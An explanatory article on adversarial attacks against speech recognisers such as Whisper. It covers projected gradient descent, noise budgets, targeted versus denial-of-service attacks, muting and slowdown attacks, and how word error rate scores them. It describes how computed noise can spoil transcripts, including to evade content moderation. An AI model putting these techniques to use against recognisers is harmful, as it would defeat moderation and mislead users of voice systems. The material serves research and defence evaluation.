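# Denial-of-service attacks on speech recognisers and their measurement by word error rate

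## How speech recognisers work and how added noise misleads them

A speech recogniser is a model that turns recorded speech into text, as used in dictation software, voice assistants and automatic captions. In a denial-of-service attack, an attacker adds faint, specially computed noise to a recording to make the transcript wrong in any way. A targeted attack has to produce a phrase the attacker chose. Researchers measure the damage by word error rate (WER), which is the number of substituted, deleted and inserted words divided by the number of words in the correct text, or reference transcript. Clean WER is the rate on unaltered recordings, and attacked WER is the rate on the same speech after the attack. To compare defences, researchers limit every attack to the same amount of noise and measure the attacked WER with each defence in place.

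### From samples to words

A digital recording is a list of numbers, or samples, each giving the air pressure at the microphone at one instant, usually on a scale from −1 to 1. Many attack studies use Whisper, a recogniser that OpenAI released in 2022. It takes audio at 16,000 samples a second and processes 30 seconds at a time (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022, *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*). Its input is therefore a list of 480,000 numbers, and its output is a string of words. The model turns one into the other using its parameters, which are numbers set during training, and the largest Whisper model has about 1.5 billion of them.

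A single sample carries almost no information about speech, so Whisper first groups the samples into overlapping windows of 25 milliseconds, one starting every 10 milliseconds, and measures the energy of each window in 80 frequency bands. A neural network, the encoder, then turns these measurements into a sequence of vectors that describe the sound around each moment. Some other recognisers skip the frequency bands and feed the raw samples to the network. The attacks below rely on calculating how the output would shift if one sample moved slightly up or down. Anyone who has the parameters can do this for either kind of recogniser, because every step is arithmetic.

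The main designs differ in how they turn the encoder's vectors into text. A connectionist temporal classification (CTC) model emits one output for every short frame of audio, either a character or a "blank". A fixed rule then merges neighbouring repeats and deletes the blanks. For example, CC-A-TT becomes CAT, where each hyphen is a blank. A double letter needs a blank between its two copies, so BEE needs something like B-E-E. Many frame sequences reduce to the same text, and training raises their total probability (Tabrej, Deb and colleagues, 2025, *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era*). Given the audio, the output for one frame does not depend on the outputs for the others, so the model can compute them all at once. This makes it fast, but it learns little about which words tend to follow which.

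Whisper is an encoder-decoder model. Its second network, the decoder, produces the transcript one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. *Improving Rare-Word Recognition of Whisper in Zero-Shot Settings* (2025) gives the rule as

$$p_i = P(y_i \mid y_{<i}, h, c)$$

where $y_{<i}$ stands for the tokens already written, $h$ for the encoder's description of the speech, and $c$ for a short prompt that can set the language and the task. So the next word depends on the sound and also on the text so far. That helps when the audio is unclear. It also means that one early mistake can affect everything after it.

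Transcripts of attacked speech differ accordingly. *TransferBreaker* (Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a Portuguese sentence about a train arriving ten minutes late, which Whisper transcribed under attack as a subtitle credit followed by thanks for watching. The output was fluent but had no connection to the speech. In other cases Whisper repeated itself in a loop. The CTC models made more local errors, such as breaking a Polish phrase into the fragments "z biory ble o bfte". A reader would notice these fragments at once but could easily mistake the subtitle credit for a real transcript.

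Both designs are in current use. Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues (2025) maintain a public ranking, the *Open ASR Leaderboard*. By their count, its open models on 27 March 2026 included 44 with a decoder that writes token by token, 26 with CTC, and eight transducers, which step through the audio frame by frame but also take earlier output into account. (Hybrid models count twice.) The best model on short English recordings had a decoder and an average WER of 5.42%. The best CTC model reached 7.40% and ran about five times as fast. *Omnilingual ASR* (2025) describes a family of models from Meta that comes in both versions, built on the same kind of encoder. On the leaderboard, its largest models have a WER of 4.39% with a decoder and 5.84% with CTC on five European languages other than English. A defence tested on only one of these designs may do better or worse on the other.

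### How an attacker finds the noise

Training works by lowering a quantity called the loss, which is small when the model gives the reference transcript a high probability and large when it does not. Training adjusts the parameters and leaves the recordings alone. An attacker does the reverse, keeping the parameters fixed and changing the recording so that the loss goes up. The signal that the attacker adds is the perturbation. Write $x$ for the recording, $y$ for the reference transcript, $\theta$ for the parameters and $\delta$ for the perturbation. The attacker then looks for

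$$\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

where $\mathcal{S}$, the noise budget, is the set of perturbations that the evaluation allows.

A faint noise can do much harm because an attacker can make thousands of tiny changes per second that all raise the loss. For very small changes $\delta_i$, the loss rises by roughly $\sum_i g_i\delta_i$, where the gradient $g_i$ is the rate at which the loss responds to sample $i$. If no sample may move by more than $\epsilon$, the sum is largest when every sample moves by the full $\epsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss, for a total gain of $\epsilon\sum_i |g_i|$. Random noise of the same size moves some samples in the direction that raises the loss and others in the direction that lowers it, so most of the effect cancels.

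Olivier and Raj (2022) compared random noise with computed perturbations in an early experiment on Whisper, reported in *There is more than one kind of robustness*. They used 75 recordings of read English, on which the largest model had a clean WER of 1.6%. Random noise as loud as the speech raised the WER to 32.6%, while a computed perturbation with one ten-thousandth of the speech's energy raised it to 34.1%. Robustness to ordinary noise, which Whisper has, evidently does not reliably predict robustness against an attacker.

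The straight-line approximation holds only close to the original recording, so a good attack takes many small steps and recalculates the direction each time. The standard method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, studied on image classifiers. It repeats three steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every sample.
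2. Move every sample by a small fixed amount in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Pull the result back inside the noise budget if it has strayed outside.

In symbols, with the gradient taken at the current version of the recording,

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)\right)$$

Here $x^t$ is the recording after $t$ rounds, $\alpha$ is the step size, $\mathrm{sgn}$ keeps only the sign of each gradient entry, and $\Pi$ pulls the recording back into the budget. Despite the word "descent" in its name, PGD raises the loss here, because the attacker wants a higher loss. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from many random points and found that the runs ended at similar losses, which suggests that other gradient methods would rarely find a much worse perturbation. They did not prove this, and their evidence comes from images.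 On a speech recogniser, PGD finds a damaging perturbation, but it may not be the most damaging one in the budget.

The gradient in step 1 requires a model's parameters, and evaluations differ in which model's parameters the attacker has. In a white-box attack, the attacker computes the perturbation with the target model's parameters. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes it on one model and uses it against another. For example, an attacker might compute it on the public version of Whisper and use it against a company's private adaptation. In an adaptive attack, which can be white-box or transfer, the attacker designs the perturbation with knowledge of the defence.

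Perturbations seem to transfer better between closely related models. Żelasko, Joshi and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Speech Recognition Systems*, saw only limited transfer between a CTC model and an encoder-decoder model trained separately. Nafez and colleagues studied private models fine-tuned (trained further) from public ones. Perturbations computed on the public originals raised the fine-tuned models' average WER from 16.4% to 92.6%. Keeping a fine-tuned model's parameters secret therefore gives little protection when the original is public.

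### How loud the noise is

Papers usually state the noise budget in one of two ways. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) compares the whole perturbation with the whole recording:

$$\mathrm{SNR}(\delta,x) = 20\log_{10}\frac{\|x\|_2}{\|\delta\|_2}$$

The double bars mean the square root of the sum of squared samples. The unit is the decibel (dB), and a higher figure means quieter noise. Each 10 dB increase divides the noise energy by ten, and each 20 dB increase divides its amplitude by ten. The max-norm bound instead limits the change to each sample, so that $|\delta_i| \le \epsilon$ for every $i$. Under this bound, PGD pulls the noise back by trimming any change larger than $\epsilon$.

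One figure can be turned into the other once the loudness of the speech is known. Take 27 dB, the limit that Nafez and colleagues set. The energy ratio is $10^{27/10}$, or about 500, so the noise has about 1/500 of the energy of the speech. The amplitude ratio is the square root of that, about 22. For speech with a root-mean-square amplitude of 0.05, the bound is

$$\epsilon = \frac{0.05}{10^{27/20}} \approx \frac{0.05}{22.4} \approx 0.0022$$

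A perturbation that moves every sample by the full 0.0022 has an SNR of exactly 27 dB (own calculation). One that leaves some samples unchanged is within the same bound but quieter, which is one reason why budgets that look equal may differ.

A fixed $\epsilon$ also affects recordings unequally, since 0.0022 is a faint hiss behind a loud voice but a serious disturbance behind a very quiet one. *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition* (Olivier and Raj, 2021) therefore chose an SNR and derived a separate bound for each recording, and the 27 dB evaluation does the same.

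As a rough guide, *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks* (2022) puts the threshold for noise that does not disturb comprehension at 20 dB and estimates that noise becomes imperceptible at 30 to 40 dB. A budget of 27 dB lies between the two. Nafez and colleagues describe their perturbations as a steady background hiss that may be faintly audible in the pauses between words. The attacked speech scored 0.97 out of 1 on an automatic measure of intelligibility, so people could still follow it easily.

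### The test recordings

Most of the evidence comes from two public collections of recorded speech. LibriSpeech consists of about 1,000 hours of English audiobooks read by volunteers. Its test recordings are divided into a "clean" part of 5.4 hours, with speakers whom recognisers transcribe more accurately, and an "other" part of 5.1 hours, with harder speakers. Mozilla's Common Voice covers more than 100 languages. Contributors around the world record themselves reading sentences aloud, and other contributors check the recordings. The microphones and rooms vary from one contributor to another.

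Clean WERs on LibriSpeech and Common Voice can differ widely. The medium-sized Whisper model had a clean WER of 1.5% in Olivier and Raj's LibriSpeech experiment. On Common Voice, Nafez and colleagues measured clean WERs of 15.3% in Polish and 38.4% in Arabic for the same size of model, before any fine-tuning. An attack that raised the WER to 40% would add 38.5 percentage points to the LibriSpeech figure but only 1.6 to the Arabic one.

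Attacks take a lot of computation, so researchers often use only part of a test set. Żelasko and colleagues used the first 100 LibriSpeech recordings, while the 2026 work on Common Voice used about four hours of speech per language.

### Changing the input or changing the model

Many defences alter the recording before it reaches the recogniser, to try to remove the perturbation while keeping the speech. Simple ones compress or filter the audio. More elaborate ones use a generative model to rebuild the speech from a reduced description, which leaves out the finest details. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) names audio transformations with consistency checks, randomized smoothing and generative purification as the main existing defences of speech recognisers. Altering the recording is attractive because the defender doesn't need to know which attack is coming and can often leave the recogniser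 unchanged.

Randomized smoothing adds random noise to the input, much stronger than the perturbation, so that an attacked recording and its original become hard to tell apart. Because this noise also makes recognition harder, the defender usually runs the recogniser several times with fresh noise and combines the results. A majority vote is enough for an image classifier but fails for transcripts, since 100 noisy runs typically gave 100 different ones in Olivier and Raj's experiments. They instead aligned the transcripts and voted word by word. On a CTC model with a clean WER of 9.7%, moderate smoothing noise raised the WER to 27%. Voting over 16 runs lowered it to 20%, and combining the vote with extra training on noisy speech lowered it to 9%.

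Without such repairs, smoothing considerably raises the WER on clean speech. When the same two researchers tried plain smoothing on a small Whisper model in 2022, the WER under attack at 35 dB fell from 90.3% to 35.6%, but the clean WER rose from 3.4% to 9.6%. Newer input defences have the same problem. On Polish speech, Nafez and colleagues measured a clean WER of 9.6% for a fine-tuned Whisper model and 23.1% for a fine-tuned model behind a generative purifier.

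Adversarial training leaves the recording alone and changes the recogniser. The defender attacks the model during training and teaches it to transcribe the attacked recordings correctly. Mądry and colleagues wrote this as one problem inside another:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

The inner part is the attack, and the outer part is ordinary training on the attack's output, averaged over the training recordings (the $\mathbb{E}$). Training is slow because the defender has to run an attack for every batch of recordings. When Nafez and colleagues fine-tuned a medium-sized Whisper model on 30 hours of Polish speech, one pass through the recordings took 0.42 hours with ordinary training and 2.91 hours with adversarial training. Adversarial training adds no computation once the model is in use. However, Żelasko and colleagues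 note that the model may remain vulnerable to kinds of attack that were not used in training.

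## Spoiling a transcript versus forcing a chosen phrase

PGD can raise the loss on the correct text, but it can also lower the loss on some other text that the attacker wants to see. These two aims have different conditions for success. Write $f(x)$ for the transcript that a recogniser produces from a recording $x$, and $t$ for a phrase the attacker has picked, which differs from the reference transcript $y$. In essence, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Whispering Under the Eaves*, define the conditions as

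$$\text{denial of service: } f(x+\delta)\neq y \qquad\qquad \text{targeted: } f(x+\delta)=t$$

Denial-of-service attacks are also called untargeted, because any text other than $y$ will do.

Taken literally, the condition for denial of service is too easy to meet, since a single wrong letter is enough. Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Speech Recognition Systems*, point out that turning "test sentence" into "test sentense" does little for an attacker. They count an attack as successful only when the character error rate, calculated like WER but with letters in place of words, exceeds 50%. Jin and colleagues use the same threshold. Nafez and colleagues require the WER under attack to be far above the clean WER but set no threshold, and Xie, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Hearing the Unspoken*, have the attacker push the WER as high as possible.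 Denial of service is therefore a matter of degree, and a "success rate" for it means little unless the threshold is known.

A targeted attack can be judged by whether the chosen phrase appears in the transcript. On Whisper, Olivier and Raj counted only exact matches. Some researchers also report the target WER, which compares the transcript with the attacker's phrase and so shows how close a near miss came. A low target WER means that the attack worked. *Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Hybrid Speech Recognition using Joint Adversarial Fine-tuning* (Joshi, Kataria and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an attacker who wants "Transfer $1000 from my account" and gets "Transfer a sand from my account". The speaker had said an unrelated sentence of six words. The target WER is then 40%, and the attacked WER, measured against the speaker's words, is 100% (own calculation). The attack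 failed to produce the transfer command but did stop the recogniser from transcribing the speaker.

### Why spoiling usually takes less noise

Any perturbation that produces $t$ also produces something other than $y$. The quietest perturbation that spoils a transcript can therefore be no louder than the quietest one that forces a given phrase:

$$\min\{\|\delta\| : f(x+\delta)\neq y\}\ \le\ \min\{\|\delta\| : f(x+\delta)=t\}$$

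A successful targeted attack is also a denial of service if any error in the transcript counts, but it may not be if, say, half the characters must be wrong. Suppose an attacker wants "fifteen" to come out as "fifty" in a long sentence. The targeted attack could succeed with almost every other word intact, and the transcript would then have too few errors to count as denial of service. This exception seldom matters in the experiments described here, because the target is usually a phrase unrelated to the speech.

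The inequality does not give the size of the gap, which depends on the recogniser. Joshi and colleagues ran PGD for 500 steps towards chosen phrases on 100 LibriSpeech recordings, against an undefended recogniser. With a max-norm bound of 0.01, the attacked WER was 97.8% and the target WER was 40.7%. To bring the target WER down to 16.5%, they had to raise the bound to 0.1, a level of noise they describe as very perceptible. The attack therefore spoiled almost all of the correct text at a tenth of the amplitude it needed to force a usable phrase.

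The results on Whisper are less uniform. On the largest model, Olivier and Raj forced a fixed sentence onto 82% of 17 recordings, with an average signal-to-noise ratio of 26.6 dB. The untargeted noise that raised the same model's WER to 34.1% was much quieter, at 40 dB. On the smallest English-only model, though, the targeted perturbations averaged 41.3 dB and worked on 94% of recordings, so choosing the words required little or no extra loudness. The difference in computing time was clearer. On the medium model, a targeted attack took about 25 minutes per recording and an untargeted one about two. In their earlier paper on smoothing, Olivier and Raj wrote that targeted attacks typically need "slightly larger perturbations", which seems a fair summary if "typically" allows for exceptions such as the smallest model.

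### When a targeted attack misses

A targeted attack that fails to produce its chosen phrase often still ruins the transcript. Żelasko and colleagues computed all their perturbations towards a wrong phrase. For the PGD attacks, they used random sentences of about the right length from the LibriSpeech training set. The target WER under PGD stayed close to 100%, so the recognisers were not producing those sentences, but the attacked WER still rose. The researchers therefore treated the PGD runs as denial of service.

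The classification is reasonable because attacks should be classified by the condition used to score them, not by the loss the attacker optimised. However, lowering the loss on a random sentence only indirectly makes the correct one unlikely, and an attack that directly raised the loss on the correct text might well do more damage within the same noise budget. The WER under attack in such runs is therefore better read as a lower bound on what denial of service can achieve.

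The same asymmetry affects defences. Joshi and colleagues placed a denoiser, trained on attacked speech, in front of their recogniser and attacked the two together at a bound of 0.1. The defence kept most of the attacker's phrases out of the transcripts, with a target WER of 93.2%, but the attacked WER was 82.8%, so most of what the speaker said was still lost. A defender who looked only at the target WER would wrongly conclude that the defence had worked.

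### Cases that strain the definition

In *Muting Whisper*, Raina, Ma and colleagues (2024) put a computed sound of 0.64 seconds in front of a recording, which made Whisper end its transcript before writing a word. One such sound per model produced empty transcripts for between 97.8% and 99.7% of the LibriSpeech test recordings across eight Whisper models. A random sound of the same length had no effect. The researchers call their objective targeted, which fits the definition with the empty text as $t$. The attack is also a denial of service, because an empty transcript deletes every word and so gives an attacked WER of exactly 100%. The target WER is undefined, because calculating it would require dividing by the zero words in $t$. Raina and colleagues therefore counted empty transcripts and the average number of words left.

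The failed attacks show why it helps to judge an attack both by whether it forces the chosen output and by how much it spoils the transcript. The medium model still produced text for about 2% of recordings, mostly long ones. The attacks on these recordings failed as targeted attacks, but they shortened the average transcript from 43.2 words to 25.0, a loss of at least roughly 42% of the words (own calculation).

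Researchers also disagree about whether an empty transcript should count as a successful attack. Jin and colleagues, who tested commercial recognisers, took empty and "NA" responses as a sign that the service had detected something odd, and removed those recordings from their results. Raina and colleagues would have scored the same response as a perfect success, so the two papers' success rates measure different things.

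Multilingual versions of Whisper detect the language of the audio before transcribing it, unless the user has specified the language. Olivier and Raj used PGD to attack only this step, pushing the detector towards English, Tagalog or Serbian with noise at 45 dB. The attack on the detector is targeted, because the detector must output one particular wrong language. But the attacker doesn't choose the words of the transcript, which in the less common languages were mostly a nonsensical mixture of the true language and the false one. At the level of the transcript, the attack is therefore a denial of service, and Olivier and Raj scored it by WER against the correct text.

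How much the attack spoils a transcript depends on the language. On Common Voice, the medium Whisper model's WER rose above 100% for Armenian and Lithuanian, which made up little of its training data. For well-represented languages such as Italian, the attack added between 16 and 60 percentage points to WER. An attacker can therefore fool the language detector completely and still leave much of a transcript readable.

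Most of the attacks so far tailor the noise to one recording. Neekhara and colleagues instead used 5,000 Common Voice recordings to compute a single perturbation, about nine seconds long, which they added unchanged to every recording. It pushed the character error rate past 50% on 89% of recordings outside that set. The perturbation was roughly 32 dB below the speech by their measure, which compares peaks. It also succeeded on 42% of recordings against a recogniser of a different design.

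Such universal perturbations can be untargeted or targeted, because reuse limits what the attacker may know about the speech but does not determine what the attacker wants from the transcript. *DUAP* (2026) traces the literature from Neekhara and colleagues' untargeted perturbation to later targeted ones. With reuse, the degree of success depends on how many transcripts are damaged as well as how badly each one is damaged.

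Neekhara and colleagues compared the attacked transcript with the recogniser's own transcript of the clean recording, not with a human reference. Their figure therefore measures how much the output changed. If the recogniser had misheard a word in the clean recording and the noise happened to correct it, the correction would count towards the attack's success.

Xie and colleagues rank attacks by how much of the speech the attacker knows, from universal perturbations, which require none of it, to attacks that use the whole recording. Attacks on live speech fall in between, because the attacker has heard the start of a sentence but not the rest. Their 2026 live attack uses a language model to guess the coming words and shapes the noise accordingly. With noise at 20 dB, it raised the WER of a CTC recogniser from about 2% to 35.6%, around three times what the best earlier live attack achieved.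 The attack can do harm even when the guess is wrong, because it only needs to make the transcript wrong, not produce a particular phrase.

*SlothSpeech* (Haque, Shah and colleagues, 2023) also calls its method a denial-of-service attack, but the aim is to slow the recogniser down. A decoder that writes token by token stops when it produces an end marker, and the attack's perturbations make that marker unlikely, so the decoder keeps writing. On LibriSpeech, a model called Speech2Text normally wrote 22 tokens per recording and took 0.22 seconds. Under attack it ran to the limit of 1,001 tokens and took 8.7 seconds. Whisper slowed much less, going from 23 tokens to 43 and from 0.38 seconds to 0.64. CTC models produce one output per frame, so they have no end marker to delay.

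Haque and colleagues described their 2023 attack as the first denial-of-service attack on speech recognisers. Gong, Ramos and colleagues had already used the name in *AudiDoS* (2019) for noise played continuously near a voice-controlled device. In a test with single spoken commands, their noise caused a 78% error rate, against 48% for random noise of equal magnitude. The claims to priority conflict only because the two papers use the term differently. In computer security, denial of service has long meant making a service unavailable, typically by exhausting its resources, as Haque and colleagues did. Gong and colleagues left the service running but made its answers useless. *Securing AI Systems* (2025) distinguishes "energy-latency attacks", which exhaust resources, from adversarial examples, which mislead predictions. *Energy-Latency Attacks* (2025), a survey, puts the 2023 speech attack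 in the former group.

WER does not measure lost availability. A recogniser that returned a perfect transcript after a minute's delay would have a WER of zero. An attack on speed may also add surplus words to the transcript, which WER would count as insertions, but these are a side effect and do not measure the delay. Muting, by contrast, ruins the transcript while eliminating nearly all of the decoder's computation.

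The two meanings differ even more in newer work. In *Never Stop Speaking*, Cheng, Xiang and colleagues (2026) attacked models that listen to speech and answer in speech, without writing a transcript in between. They counted a success when the answer ran to the maximum of 1,024 tokens, which happened for 87% of recordings on one model and 84% on another. WER does not apply here because there is no reference transcript. The attack is also designed to preserve the meaning of what the user said, so that the long answer stays sensible, whereas a denial-of-service attack that spoils a transcript aims to lose that meaning.

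### Which attack matters more

Joshi and colleagues write that untargeted attacks merely induce transcription errors and "are not of as much concern" for speech recognition. Their bank transfer example suggests why. A forced phrase can make a voice assistant do something its owner never asked for. A garbled command usually makes it do nothing, or something obviously wrong, and the owner can repeat the request. They still list WER under attack among their main measures, using it to judge whether the attacker "succeed[ed] in denial of service".

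Nafez and colleagues argue in their 2026 paper that spoiled transcripts matter, because an attacker may simply want an unreliable transcript to escape moderation, keyword search, audit logs or compliance monitoring. Olivier and Raj had made a similar point about Whisper. If a platform transcribes uploads to find hateful content, an uploader can evade the filter with an untargeted attack. Raina and colleagues make the same point about muting.

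The two sides assume different victims. An attack on a voice assistant harms the speaker, and the attacker gains most by choosing the words. With a moderation filter, the speaker is the attacker, who already controls the recording, can take as long as needed to compute the noise, and has no use for any particular false transcript. Denial of service is the whole goal in this case, so calling it the lesser attack seems mistaken.

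It is harder to tell how often this would work, because Nafez and colleagues measured error rates and did not test whether a filter missed anything. A single error can make a search for one banned word fail, but the search can also succeed in a transcript that is otherwise nonsense.

Voice assistants are also vulnerable to untargeted attacks. *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World* (2025) considers added noise that stops a voice agent from recognising innocent users' commands. This is a nuisance when someone wants music and could be more serious in a car, though a targeted attack on the same agent would still be worse.

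Jin and colleagues built AudioShield for callers who fear that an eavesdropper is running a speech recogniser over their intercepted conversations. Software on the caller's side alters the speech before sending it, but the person at the other end can still understand it. The researchers computed the alteration on one public model, steering the transcript towards phrases such as "open the door", and then used it against recognisers they had no access to. They did not need the chosen phrase to appear. In one example, "one season, they might do well" was transcribed as "most of the time".

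The system pushed the character error rate to 50% or more on 90.6% of recordings with Google's commercial recogniser, 77.8% with Amazon's and 85.4% with the newest Whisper model tested. These are strong results for a system that had no access to its target. They are less reassuring as privacy protection, because 9% to 22% of recordings fell short of the threshold, and half-wrong text may still contain a name or an address.

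These callers want a high WER under attack. A defence that helps a recogniser resist added noise would protect both a moderation filter and an eavesdropper, and WER does not distinguish between the two.

### Does resisting every error rule out every chosen phrase?

Joshi and colleagues, like Żelasko and colleagues, tested their defences against both denial-of-service and targeted attacks. Nafez and colleagues used only denial-of-service attacks. They argue that this might be enough in principle, because a sufficiently strong guarantee against untargeted attacks would also exclude targeted ones.

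1. For a given recording, the recogniser returns exactly the reference transcript under every perturbation in the noise budget: $f(x+\delta)=y$ for all $\delta\in\mathcal{S}$.
2. The attacker's phrase differs from the reference transcript: $t\neq y$.
3. The targeted attacker has to stay within the same noise budget $\mathcal{S}$.

It follows that $f(x+\delta)\neq t$ for every perturbation available to the attacker, whatever phrase the attacker chose. The argument is valid and uses the contrapositive of the earlier inequality. If forcing a phrase always spoils the transcript, then an attacker who cannot spoil the transcript cannot force a phrase either.

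The second premise is true by definition, so the argument depends on the other two. The first is very demanding because it covers every perturbation in the budget, including those that no attack has yet found. It also covers $\delta=0$, so it fails for any recording that the recogniser gets wrong without an attack. A slightly weaker premise, that the transcript never changes, whether right or wrong, would still exclude every phrase except the recogniser's output on the clean recording.

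Weakening the guarantee further allows some chosen phrases. For example, a guarantee that limits the attacked WER of each recording to 10% excludes any target that differs from the reference transcript by more than that, such as an unrelated command. But it permits two errors in a twenty-word sentence, so it does not rule out deleting the word "not", which is a single error.

An average WER gives no protection of this sort. Suppose an attacker forces a ten-word phrase, with no words in common with the speech, onto five of 100 ten-word recordings. If the recogniser transcribes the other 95 perfectly, the average attacked WER is 5% (own calculation). That would look like an excellent defence, even though the attack succeeded completely on five recordings. A measured average also reflects only the perturbations that one particular attack produced, not every perturbation within the budget.

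The third premise can fail in practice too. Joshi and colleagues fine-tuned a recogniser on attacks with bounds of up to 0.02 and added light random noise to its input. At a bound of 0.01, this helped against both kinds of attack, lowering the attacked WER from 97.8% to 68.8% and raising the target WER from 40.7% to 91.1%. But against louder noise, at a bound of 0.1, the defended recogniser was if anything easier to control, with a target WER of 10.0% compared with 16.5% for the undefended model.

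Nafez and colleagues limit their claims to what the argument supports. Their defence has an average WER of 27.8% under attack from perturbations computed on the public models, and they state that they provide no such guarantee.

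## How word error rate counts the damage

To calculate WER, a scoring program counts the edits that separate the recogniser's output from the reference transcript. With $S$ substituted words, $D$ deleted words, $I$ inserted words and $N$ words in the reference transcript,

$$\mathrm{WER}=\frac{S+D+I}{N}$$

The counts depend on how the program lines up the two texts. The standard definition, which von Neumann, Boeddeker and colleagues (2025) restate in *Word Error Rate Definitions and Algorithms for Long-Form Multi-talker Speech Recognition*, uses the alignment that needs the fewest edits. If the program matched words by position instead, one missing word near the start could make every later word look wrong.

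### Finding the fewest edits

Khare, Aralikatte and Mani (2018), in *Adversarial Black-Box Attacks on Automatic Speech Recognition Systems using Multi-Objective Evolutionary Optimization*, give an early example of an attacked transcript. The speaker said "the one you are blocking" and the recogniser wrote "the money of locking". To score it, the program fills in a table in which $d(i,j)$ is the smallest number of edits that turns the first $i$ words of the reference transcript into the first $j$ words of the output:

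$$d(i,j)=\min\begin{cases}d(i-1,j)+1 & \text{(delete a word)}\\ d(i,j-1)+1 & \text{(insert a word)}\\ d(i-1,j-1)+[r_i\neq h_j] & \text{(match or substitute)}\end{cases}$$

Here $r_i$ and $h_j$ are the two words being compared, and the bracket equals 1 if they differ and 0 otherwise. The table for this sentence follows (own calculation).

| | start | the | money | of | locking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
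| **start** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| **the** | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| **one** | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| **you** | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| **are** | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| **blocking** | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The bottom right entry gives four edits, so the WER is 4/5, or 80%. One alignment pairs "one" with "money", "you" with "of" and "blocking" with "locking", and deletes "are". Deleting "you" and pairing "are" with "of" also gives four edits. "Locking" sounds almost like "blocking", but it counts as a full error, just as "money" does.

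The total is more reliable than its breakdown into types. Von Neumann and colleagues point out that the program minimises the number of errors, so it usually merges an insertion and a deletion into one substitution where it can. If a recogniser drops a phrase and outputs a different one in its place, most of the errors will count as substitutions.

The mix of errors also varies without any attack. For Google's Gemini on English recorded in quiet conditions, *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026) counted 3.7% extra words, 2.1% wrong words and 1.1% missing words. In the other languages the paper tested, Gemini had 7.8% wrong words and 0.9% extra words. A large share of extra words among the errors under attack is therefore hard to interpret without the same recogniser's error breakdown on the clean recordings.

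### Clean, attacked and target WER

Attack studies use the same edit count for three different rates. Write $d(a,b)$ for the number of edits between two whole texts and $|b|$ for the number of words in $b$. Then

$$\text{clean}=\frac{d(f(x),y)}{|y|}\qquad\text{attacked}=\frac{d(f(x+\delta),y)}{|y|}\qquad\text{target}=\frac{d(f(x+\delta),t)}{|t|}$$

If there is a defence, $f$ includes it. Żelasko and colleagues report the clean WER to show how much the defence affects accuracy in normal use. They call the attacked WER "ground-truth WER". Subtracting the clean WER from the attacked WER makes sense because both compare the output with the same text, but it does not make sense to subtract either from the target WER, which uses a different text.

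Some researchers compare the attacked output with the recogniser's own clean output, $f(x)$, instead of the correct text. Neekhara and colleagues scored their universal perturbation this way, Khare and colleagues used the comparison in their search for a perturbation, and Xie and colleagues use it to define the attacker's aim. But the rates that Xie and colleagues report must be measured against the correct text, because they give a clean WER of about 2%, and comparing the clean output with itself would give zero.

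The clean WER limits how much this choice can matter. Going from one text to another by way of a third never takes fewer edits than going directly, so

$$\big|\,d(f(x+\delta),y)-d(f(x+\delta),f(x))\,\big|\ \le\ d(f(x),y)$$

The two edit counts differ by at most the number of errors in the clean transcript. On LibriSpeech, where a good recogniser gets about 2% of the words wrong, the difference is negligible. The medium Whisper model has a clean WER of 38.4% on Arabic, so there the difference could be as large as 38 edits per 100 words spoken.

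### Counting characters instead

Character error rate (CER) applies the same formula to characters, usually including spaces. Turning the 24 characters of "the one you are blocking" into "the money of locking" takes eight edits, so the CER is 33%, compared with a WER of 80% (own calculation). Replacing "blocking" with "locking" counts as one deleted letter rather than a whole wrong word.

Researchers prefer CER for languages such as Thai and Chinese, which do not put spaces between words, because WER would depend on where someone chose to divide the words. *What is lost in Normalization?* (2024) left Thai out of its WER charts for this reason. CER also suits languages that combine several units of meaning into one long word, because WER counts the whole word as wrong even if only the ending is.

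Thennal D K, Gopinath and colleagues (2024), in *Advocating Character Error Rate for Multilingual ASR Evaluation*, argue for using character error rate (CER) everywhere. They compare two versions of an English sentence, one with British spelling and one with American. Four words differ, two in spelling and two only in punctuation or capitalisation, which gives a WER of 44.4% and a CER of 6.7%. They also asked 20 people per language to rate transcripts from four recognisers. CER matched the human rankings slightly but consistently better than WER did, with average correlations of 0.75 against 0.70 in English, 0.51 against 0.47 in Malayalam and 0.46 against 0.41 in Arabic. The raters saw ordinary recognition errors, which may not resemble those an attack produces.

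The same attack produces a lower CER than WER, because even unrelated sentences in the same language share letters. Nafez and colleagues attacked four public models in three languages. Across the twelve cases, WER ranged from 102.0% to 171.0%, while CER never exceeded 89.1%. When they used the same perturbations against fine-tuned models, the average WER was 92.6%, with a CER of 48.3%. The 50% CER that Neekhara and colleagues and Jin and colleagues require for a successful attack is therefore a stricter condition than a 50% WER would be.

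### Why the rate can pass 100%

Every word of the reference transcript is either correct, substituted or deleted. If $C$ is the number of correct words, then $N=S+D+C$, and

$$\mathrm{WER}>100\%\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad I>C$$

The word error rate (WER) exceeds 100% when the output has more inserted words than correct ones. Deletions alone cannot cause this, since a recogniser cannot delete more words than the speaker said. If no words are correct, the WER is $\max(N,M)/N$, where $N$ is the number of words spoken and $M$ is the number in the output.

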